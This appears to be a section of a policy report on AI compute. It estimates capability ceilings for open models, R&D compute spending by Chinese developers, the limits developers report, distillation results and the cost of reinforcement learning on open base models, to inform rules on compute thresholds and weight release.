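Average scores are a poor guide to the best result someone could get from an open model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this ceiling from about 5,000 existing sets of results and more than 2,000 new ones, nearly all for open models. For each amount of pre-training compute, they find the score that 98% of models built on a base trained with that much compute do not exceed. They then fit an S-shaped curve through those scores, so the ceiling rises with compute and eventually levels off.

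The performance ceiling excludes the top 2% of models because leaderboards contain outliers, and a ceiling based on them would mostly measure which models had been trained on the test. For example, a model with "Benchmaxx" (slang for tuning a model to score well on benchmarks) in its name scored 48% on a hard mathematics test. It was built on Meta's smallest Llama 3.2, and the next best model from the same base scored 8%.

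For a base model pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated ceilings are:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some early rise |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Rising |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning about stories | 54% | Stable |
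| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

To test stability, Zhang and colleagues estimated each ceiling from one period's models and counted how many of the next period's models exceeded it, which should be 2% if nothing had changed. On the four stable benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. The last three of the four periods were only three months long, so this shows only that the ceilings held for months.

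A longer check covered about 2,400 open models from April 2024 to March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard. The old ceilings still held for nearly all of them, except in mathematics, where the gains came mostly from base models with a lot of pre-training compute and small base models showed little sign of improvement.

How much post-training can add depends heavily on the type of skill. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the ceiling, while in mathematics they start far below it. By the end of the period the data cover, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on the mathematics test but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear lead.

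An unsigned online reproduction of *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reimplemented the method from the paper's equations and matched all six of the paper's ceilings to within 0.05 percentage points. It used the same released scores, so it confirms the calculation but could not detect faults in the data.

The stable ceiling on MMLU-Pro fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that shared progress on the same exam was flat after an early rise. Both studies use data from the same leaderboard, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent. The stable ceiling is also hard to reconcile with estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls many times over each year. One possible reason for the difference is that those estimates include tests of mathematics and coding, where post-training helps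 more. Another is that Zhang and colleagues kept the leaderboard's testing procedure, which predates reasoning models. A model that reasons at length before answering might score above their ceilings.

These ceilings come closer than anything else in either study to measuring what people can do with open weights. The earlier example of a ten-week project on sixteen chips assumed that post-training could improve a model as much as ten times more pre-training would. That assumption looks much too high for a knowledge exam like MMLU-Pro and may be too low for mathematics. Post-training might therefore make an old open model far better at a dangerous task that depends on reasoning, but leave it poor at one that depends on specialised knowledge it never learned.

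If governments stopped new releases of general models' weights, the ceilings would suggest how far outsiders could go with the general models already released. Some of the rise in mathematics may have come from training on stronger models' outputs, which Zhang and colleagues do not count as compute, so the rise might slow if those outputs became harder to get. But a ceiling that leaves out the best 2% of models is a poor safety margin, because one exceptional model is enough to spread a dangerous capability if its developer publishes the weights.

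## Company accounts and developers' statements about what limits them

A regression on finished models counts only the compute in their final training runs. Developers also need chips to try out ideas, generate training data and serve customers. A shortage of chips for any of these could slow them down, and so could a lack of good data, researchers or money. A few companies have published enough about their spending to show roughly where their compute goes, and developers often say what they are short of.

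### What MiniMax and Z.ai spent

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with the cost of training the models each company had released. They took an estimate of each model's training compute and converted it to dollars:

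cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume Nvidia's H800 chip for nearly all the models, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. They put utilisation, the fraction of that speed a run achieves in practice, at 15 to 35% for pre-training, and the price of an hour on one chip at $1.50 to $3.00. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million. Across the full ranges of utilisation and price, the cost would be between $12 million and $56 million.

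Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from such ranges. They also set the spending period three months earlier than the release period, because companies pay for research well before they release the resulting model. For example, they matched the models MiniMax released in 2025 to its spending from October 2024 to September 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from their central estimates.

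| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Cost of final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

"Everything else" covers tests at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and whole models that a company trains but never releases.

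MiniMax's share is the least certain. Denain and Wu attribute about 40% of its training compute to Hailuo 02, a video generator that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The top of that range exceeds the central estimate for all of MiniMax's final runs combined. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. This figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. It is therefore unclear from these data whether MiniMax divides its compute differently from OpenAI. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% and 1 to 10%, and the lower one would make that part of training considerably more expensive.

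A share of spending also differs from a share of computation, because experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does when jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them. If Z.ai's other work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for 12.3% of its spending but 22% of its operations. However, Z.ai's figure covers only the computing services it bought from others, so any R&D on its own hardware would make the true share of final runs smaller.

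Even with these corrections, final runs take a minority of R&D compute spending. This matters for compute thresholds, which apply to single runs. On the assumptions above, Z.ai's final runs over a year total about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of its individual models probably stayed below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The company spent seven times as much on the experiments behind these models as on the final runs, but an experiment would count only if it was itself a very large run.

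### Whether a follower can skip the experiments

These accounts could mean that compute limits companies mainly by limiting their experiments. A company short of chips tests fewer ideas, which makes its final training run worse, whatever the run's size. But a follower might be able to skip those experiments. Final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion R&D compute spending, so a company that already knew which methods worked could in principle have repeated those runs for about $0.5 billion.

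Denain and Wu reason that if followers do save in this way, they should put a larger share of their compute into final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because the data cover only three companies and the error bars are so wide.

Absolute spending is more informative than shares of the budget. Outside its final runs, OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. Some of that went on research and products that neither Chinese company attempted, and OpenAI had the better models. Still, Chinese models as a group have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. If Chinese companies can stay that close while spending a few percent as much on exploration, they are evidently skipping most of that work, even if the exploration they still do takes up most of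 their budgets.

The lag calculation also depends on how a follower divides its compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's R&D compute has final runs a tenth as large only if it divides that compute the same way. The table assumes that the leader uses 9.6% of its R&D compute for final runs and that frontier effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier examples.

| Follower's share on final runs | Gap in final-run compute | Saving behind a four-month lag |
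|---|---|---|
| 9.6%, like OpenAI | 10-fold | 4.1 |
| 12.3%, like Z.ai | 7.8-fold | 3.2 |
| 22.6%, like MiniMax | 4.2-fold | 1.7 |
| 96%, with almost no experiments | None | None |

If a follower divided its compute the way MiniMax appears to, it would need only a modest saving from borrowed models or better methods to stay four months behind. No company could operate like the one in the last row, because every company has to adapt other people's methods to its own data and chips.

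### Inventing faster than the leaders

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, doubted that trailing developers could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. The argument depends on whether new methods help trailing developers more than they help the leaders.

A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for more efficient methods. DeepSeek developed one for attention (the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another) and another for reinforcement learning. Leading companies may also avoid risky ideas, since a failed run costs them many times more. But Ho points out that testing an idea at scale takes compute, and that the leading companies can outbid others for researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about half as much after adjusting for purchasing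 power.

Ho's historical evidence is that Google and OpenAI, which both had a lot of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. In a footnote, Ho acknowledges that these inventions may not have required much compute. If so, the evidence may show only that these companies employed the people who had the ideas.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) puts the model's overall scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. That is below most estimates of how fast efficiency improves each year across the whole field, so by Moonshot's own figure, the company was not inventing faster than everyone else. Many people still took the model as proof of exceptional invention. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, who wrote that a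 talented small team with strong research had made up for much of its compute deficit.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reaches a similar view in *On Kimi K3*. Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Mowshowitz thinks its performance in practical use may be roughly what one would expect from a Kimi model of that size.

### Copying ideas that already work

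Ho takes copying more seriously because it happens often and sometimes quickly. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 but published only an outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Ho roughly estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI announced o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months. Ho has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

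News that something is possible can help other companies, because it shows them where to put their effort. But Ho doubts that copying is worth a factor of ten. A company that understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and at fifteenfold growth a year, the frontier's effective compute doubles in that time. Leaders can also copy followers, most easily when the followers publish their methods and weights. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their compute on research, which suggests that copying does not remove the need for it.

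Ho also cites an economics paper that found a firm's market value rises 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%. As Ho admits, this result is hard to compare with a gap in compute. Market value reflects competition as well as knowledge, so the figure adds little to the case.

The spread of a dangerous capability depends more on how quickly newcomers can reach a level others have passed than on who takes the lead, and copying seems to help newcomers greatly. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert as saying that some Chinese companies began building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many got near the best open models in just six months. Those companies could learn from DeepSeek's papers and weights.

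According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot took Kimi K3's method of compressing attention from DeepSeek-V2 and improved on DeepSeek-V3's way of spreading work among "experts", sub-networks of which only a few handle each token. Moonshot has in turn published its own software and methods for others to use. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, considers this habit of building on one another's published work an advantage that American companies cannot easily match.

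A rule against releasing general models' weights would weaken this exchange but not end it. Developers could still publish papers, hire one another's staff and infer from a product that some method works. But much of the practical detail comes with the weights and code, and companies that couldn't release a model might publish less about how they built it. Followers would then have to repeat more of the experiments themselves. Such experiments already take most of their R&D compute, so this could slow them considerably, though nobody has measured by how much.

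### How large the runs are

The tenfold gap in training compute between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 depends on Ho's guess for o1. Ho assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion pre-training tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot lists 104 billion active parameters for Kimi K3, but its launch announcement gives no figure for training compute. By the same calculation, K3's run would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP if Moonshot used more than about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than for K2. At 30 trillion tokens, it would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

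| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Published size and token count |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | Published size, assuming 16 to 30 trillion tokens |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Ho's guess |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's list and estimates from cluster size |

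If the assumption about tokens is right, the strongest open model of summer 2026 used less pre-training compute than a closed model released almost a year and a half earlier. It was still much better, which illustrates how much methods and post-training had improved in that time.

The figures also suggest that Moonshot needed scale as well as efficiency. To keep up with a frontier whose effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a company that gains 2.5-fold from better methods must also use six times as much compute. For Kimi K3, that would mean 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 29 trillion tokens. The Kimi K3 technical report similarly argues that open developers have advanced quickly in post-training and inference but neglected the size of their pre-training runs, and that the gap to closed models will widen unless this changes.

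Estimates of total chip supply put American companies far ahead of Chinese ones. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites one estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's whole AI industry. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was catching up on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks.

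By most accounts, Chinese developers' supply of compute has since improved. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert said that over the previous six to nine months, Chinese companies had massively increased their use of chips obtained around export controls, including chips in countries such as Malaysia. Lambert thought they had far more compute than when they trained their previous generation of models. Domestic chips had improved too. In May, Lambert had said that only tiny models were trained on Huawei's chips. By July, the delivery company Meituan had released a LongCat model it said it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

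Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models, as Moonshot acknowledged. Critics still treated it as a refutation of SemiAnalysis, which had described Chinese companies days before the launch as "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". If Moonshot also had many more chips than a year before, its progress is what one would expect if compute had been holding it back.

### What developers say about chips

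Lambert toured most of the leading Chinese AI companies in April 2026 and heard complaints about the shortage of Nvidia chips everywhere he went. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* describes all of the companies as limited by this shortage. They would buy more chips if they could.

The clearest sign of a shortage of training compute came from a Chinese company that told Lambert how long its pre-training run had taken. Lambert recalled being astonished by the length in Shao (2026), *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, an interview whose only transcript is AI-generated. American companies try to keep such runs to a few months because so much depends on a single attempt. The Chinese company had a smaller cluster, so it had to train for longer. Such a shortage causes delay even when the model gets as much compute as its developer intended. For example, a run that takes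 six months instead of three adds three months to the developer's lag.

Developers occasionally acknowledge similar limits in technical reports. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from South Korea, says that a fixed budget of time and chips left the model modestly behind others of similar size that had more training compute. The developers also kept certain communication within groups of eight chips because the links between machines were slower, which restricted the designs they could try. More chips of the same kind would not have removed this restriction without faster links.

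In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert recalls shocking Moonshot's staff by joking that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 3,000 H100s could repeat Kimi K2's entire pre-training in about 12 days. Lambert's number was not a measurement, but if it was even roughly accurate, one OpenAI researcher could run experiments at a scale Moonshot had to reserve for a flagship model.

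Serving customers competes with training for chips. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to serve them. Z.ai told Lambert's group in April that it was processing 5.5 trillion tokens a day. If its models used 32 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K2 does, that would take about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. At that rate, Z.ai would use as much compute as Kimi K2's whole pre-training run in under nine days. The true figure could be much lower, because providers often count repeated text that their systems have stored and barely need to process.

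Lambert told Shao that the cost of serving models also limits their size. A Chinese company could train a model as large as GPT-4.5 but would struggle to offer it to customers, so it has little reason to build one. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, similarly says of Moonshot that a small company may be able to build a frontier model but not afford to serve it.

Chinese developers have much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, but Lambert and Florian Brand, who analyses open models with him, think they can use a larger share of it for training because fewer people use their products. Companies with many customers can run their models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. An open developer can also publish its weights and let others serve the model, so a shortage of chips for serving limits its income much more than it limits what people can do with its models.

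### Data, talent and money

Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts and a program scores. Lambert reports in Interconnects that American companies pay more than $10 million for some individual environments and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. The total is more than MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year before its listing. Chinese developers told him that the data sold in China was often poor, so their own researchers spent much of their time building environments. ByteDance and Alibaba could also use their own labelling teams.

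Ordinary text is scarce as well. Moonshot's researchers write in *Kimi K2* that they generated synthetic data to "squeeze the intelligence" out of the good text they had. For the same reason, they chose a training method that lets the model learn more from each token. A company with plenty of chips but little good text would face the same limit, so a lack of compute does not cause it.

In early 2026, a researcher in Beijing told Grace Shao, the journalist who interviewed Lambert, that American companies sometimes pay tens of millions of dollars for an unusual data set and the exclusive right to use it. The researcher said Chinese companies wait two or three months for the exclusive period to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. One researcher's account is thin evidence, but such deals could plausibly cause a lag that more chips would not shorten.

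By July, Lambert was hearing about new Chinese data companies and about developers eager to buy from them. Either the market had changed within three months or the developers had not told the whole story in April. Brand said he would put "error bars" on what the developers had told the visitors.

Lambert expects closed companies to gain most from data in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where experts charge hundreds of dollars an hour to create tasks. Closed companies also learn from how large numbers of people use their products. This advantage would be hard to copy from published weights, though nobody has yet shown how much it adds.

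Visitors found talent to be the only abundant input. Many of the main contributors at Chinese companies are students, who learn quickly and, Lambert thinks, are more willing than American stars to do unglamorous work for the sake of the whole model. He thinks they are especially well suited to building what others have shown is possible. Some academic leaders he met wanted more original research, while some people in industry doubted that the education system would soon produce it. If talent limits these companies, it limits their chances of opening a new field more than their ability to follow others.

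An employee of one of the companies partly disagreed in a comment under Lambert's article, writing that rivalry between Chinese companies is real and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. The employee also doubted that a strong engineering culture would be enough to build superintelligence.

Lambert expects Chinese open developers to run short of money before anything else. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he forecasts that they will have trouble raising funds as soon as late 2026 and that their models will fall behind three to nine months after that. They have raised far less than their American rivals. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind in December 2026, but that is too early to disprove the forecast.

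It is hard to tell whether a developer is limited by money or by chips. Patel says that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. If so, a developer that blames the chip supply may just have too small a budget. But Moonshot turned away people who wanted to pay for Kimi K3, so at least at that time it was short of chips, not demand.

A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that the company needed less of everything simply because it was trying to catch up, which is cheaper than pushing the frontier. This is consistent with the small sums MiniMax and Z.ai spend on exploration. It also suggests that a follower's costs would rise sharply if it took the lead.

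### Motives behind the statements

Nearly everyone who gives these accounts gains from being believed. Lambert notes that Chinese companies need to look close to the frontier to attract investors and users. This gives them reason to play down their shortages, which makes their admissions more credible. Moonshot conceded in its announcement of Kimi K3 that the model trailed two closed models and was noticeably worse to use. In April 2026, Epoch AI quoted Z.ai's Tang Jie as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

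A company may also exaggerate a shortage of chips, because a shortage is a less embarrassing explanation for a weak model than poor research and supports requests for public money or looser export controls. Kimi K3's technical report argues for larger pre-training runs, a position that favours the company that had just built the largest open model.

Americans also have interests on both sides of the question. Somaia observes that if compute decides who leads, export controls and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres are justified. Lambert builds and promotes open models, and told Shao that he was considering starting a company to adapt them. He is frank about this, and his forecasts have often underestimated how well open models would do. In February 2026, he wrote that the leaders had surprisingly small leads given their far greater resources.

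That surprise may be misplaced, because Lambert suggests that benchmark indices rise with the logarithm of compute, so a large advantage in chips produces only a small one in points. A tenfold gap in compute alone predicts a lag of seven to eleven months, and the best estimate of the actual lag in spring 2026 was six to ten months. However, Ho reports that the gap in training compute between open and closed models has grown somewhat while the lag has stayed roughly constant. If that continues, the trailing developers must be using chips more efficiently or learning more from one another.

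The visits are imperfect evidence. Lambert told Shao that companies were courting Western audiences, that two to five communications staff usually attended, and that some researchers had their managers in the room. DeepSeek, the company other developers most admired, did not take part. The visitors' findings about chips are still believable because so many companies said the same thing and it agrees with accounts filed for investors, which a company can't embellish as freely as a conversation.

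### The inputs in order of evidence

The ranking below is for companies that build new general models and trail the frontier by months.

| Rank | Input | Best evidence that it limits them | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips for training | Much smaller runs than closed developers' runs, very long runs on small clusters, admissions in technical reports | Few companies publish run sizes |
| 2 | Chips for experiments | Most R&D compute spending in all three sets of accounts | Followers seem able to skip many experiments |
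| 3 | Chips for serving | Moonshot's pause in subscriptions | Limits income and model size more than ability |
| 4 | Data and environments | Developers' complaints, large purchases by American companies | Accounts changed within three months, and late buyers pay less |
| 5 | Money | Small budgets and Lambert's forecast | Hard to separate from chips, and no decline so far |
| 6 | Talent | Higher American salaries | Visitors found plenty of people able to follow |

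The order of the top two is a close call. The listing documents are the firmest evidence here, but they show where money goes, not what a company would gain from having more. The evidence on training comes from more varied sources and includes a direct effect on quality or delay. If the question were only whether a shortage exists, serving would come first, because Moonshot gave up revenue because of one.

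Most of these shortages would not affect someone who fine-tunes an open general model, because that requires few experiments, no capacity to serve the public and perhaps only a small amount of specialised data.

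## Experiments on building from stronger or open models

How much compute someone needs to build a dangerous general AI depends on whether they can use a stronger model's answers, a published model's weights, or both. A rule against publishing the weights of general models would stop new ones from becoming available to download, but companies with closed models would still sell answers.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

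Distillation, as most developers now practise it, has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, many of them problems whose answers a program can check.
2. A strong model, the teacher, writes several answers to each prompt, including its reasoning.
3. The developer throws away answers that are wrong or unreadable.
4. A weaker model, the student, trains on the rest by learning to predict each token of an answer from the prompt and the tokens before it.

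The last step trains the student to minimize −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that token. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, so it learns more from each token. Customers of closed models usually get only the text, not these probabilities.

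DeepSeek tested the text-only method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It collected about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. About half were mathematics and a quarter were code. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on these examples, without reinforcement learning. It tested the resulting models on benchmarks including AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American secondary-school students, and LiveCodeBench, which tests programming.

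| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
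| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Training the 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over the examples takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. Sixteen H100s could do that in under a day at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. Training Qwen3-32B, a later model of the same size, took more than 8,000 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate.

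DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher, and it reached only 47.0% on AIME. If each step used 512 answers averaging 5,000 tokens, that run took about eight times as much compute as one pass over the teacher's examples. By that estimate, distillation used less compute and worked better for a model of this size.

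The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only about half as high on LiveCodeBench. Its 33.8% on GPQA-Diamond was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options. Anyone who tested it only on competition mathematics would greatly overestimate how much compute distillation saves.

### Where the several-fold estimate comes from

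Ho started from these Qwen models in guessing that distillation cuts a trailing developer's compute needs several-fold. Epoch AI found that ordinary models had needed several times as much pre-training compute to match the Qwen models' scores on GPQA-Diamond, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. Ho distrusts a saving that varies so widely between two tests, and looked for cases where a model had kept a broad range of abilities.

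Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because the models were the same size, it also used a sixth of the compute. Its developers used other improvements besides distillation, so Ho treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models, whose speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. This probably understates the gap between them, since many everyday questions are too easy to show a difference, and Ho notes that mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

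One case is measured in tokens and the other in parameters, and neither compares a model trained with distillation to the same model trained without it. The Qwen results are more relevant than Ho's essay suggests. Ho states in a footnote that the Qwen students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, which is all an outside company could do with a closed model's answers.

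A several-fold saving in compute would be more than enough to explain a lag of six to ten months. At fifteenfold growth a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute needs only about a 2.6-fold saving to stay six months behind.

The saving shrinks if the student is much smaller than its teacher. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could keep the same broad abilities. Closed companies could also reserve their best models for themselves or selected customers, leaving followers with a weaker teacher.

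Student models also need their own reinforcement learning to get the most out of distillation. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects results from developers who added it to DeepSeek's distilled models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 28.9% to 43.1% on AIME, and the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 72.6% to 79.7%, which matches R1. For skills such as using software over many steps, a follower would have to build or buy environments for its model to practise in, because the teacher's answers do not replace them.

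### The allegations of copying

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaching its terms by collecting Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models. The table converts the alleged number of exchanges into tokens, using Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 per exchange, and compares the result with the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1.

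| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main targets | Approximate tokens | Compared with R1's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 billion | A third |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, images | 34 billion | 8 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 130 billion | 30 times |

DeepSeek's alleged total looks too small to account for all of a model's abilities. But Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and grades can guide reinforcement learning without the student model copying any of Claude's text.

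Lambert thought that as much data as MiniMax's alleged total could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Training on it would also take little compute. One pass over 130 billion tokens would take a model with 32 billion active parameters about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train Kimi K2. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If so, this kind of copying can start almost as soon as a model is on sale.

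Anthropic concludes that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports the export controls that this conclusion would help justify. Its counts measure how much material the companies collected, but not how much that material improved their models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the material.

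OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a House committee, according to Just Security. In November 2026, after a seven-month joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. They also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so some of what China gets from the United States comes through ordinary business.

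The committees received classified briefings but also consulted leading American AI developers, so their finding adds official weight to the allegations but is not fully independent of the companies that made them. "Much of" the progress is also too vague a measure to convert into an amount of compute saved.

DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1's base model was trained only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek denies deliberately including such text in the final phase of pre-training. This account does not address Anthropic's later accusation about Claude.

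DeepSeek also applied R1's reinforcement learning method to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, before OpenAI announced o1, so the model could not have learned from a reasoning model's answers. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. The method therefore works without a reasoning model to copy, though the test does not show how much copying would have added.

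If models can gain ability from other models' answers posted on the public web, companies with closed models cannot stop all of this borrowing by controlling who uses their products. Epoch AI mentions attempts to trace such borrowing through the words that models overuse, which suggest that DeepSeek switched from learning from OpenAI's models to learning from Google's. Ho is unsure how much to trust these attempts, having also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

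### Adding reasoning to an open base model

The best-documented example of further training is R1-Zero, an early version of R1 that DeepSeek made from its open base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers and a program gives each one a reward r, mainly for being correct. Training then uses each answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

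Suppose two of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each right answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the two right ones.

If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving it gets at least one right answer in only 15% of such groups. At a 15.6% chance, which was V3-Base's initial score on AIME, the figure is 93%. This may help explain why DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed, while models of 32 billion or more improved substantially. DeepSeek observed that the small models began to repeat themselves when their answers got longer.

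DeepSeek's training run raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, probably with a small fraction of the compute used in pre-training. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 answers, with answers limited to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the limit, the model would have written about 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens. Writing them, comparing them with a reference copy of the model and training on them takes about ten operations per active parameter per token, or about 8 × 10²² FLOP in total. That is 2.4% of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used in pre-training. The true share was probably well below that because most answers would have been shorter, although the calculation leaves out the extra work of attending to long texts.

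R1-Zero therefore supports the earlier assumption that a project using about 1% of the original compute can greatly improve an open model. It also shows that the sixteen chips in the example have too little memory to train all the parameters of a model as large as V3. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, the chips could perform 8 × 10²² operations in about two months, but together they have only about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory. Such training needs several terabytes, and so something like a hundred chips. A builder with fewer would have to choose a smaller model or train only a small set of added weights.

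The gains were largest in the skills DeepSeek trained. The finished R1 scored twice as high on AIME as DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base with ordinary post-training. On a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%. On a set of real software repairs, R1 scored 49.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because each attempt took too long to check.

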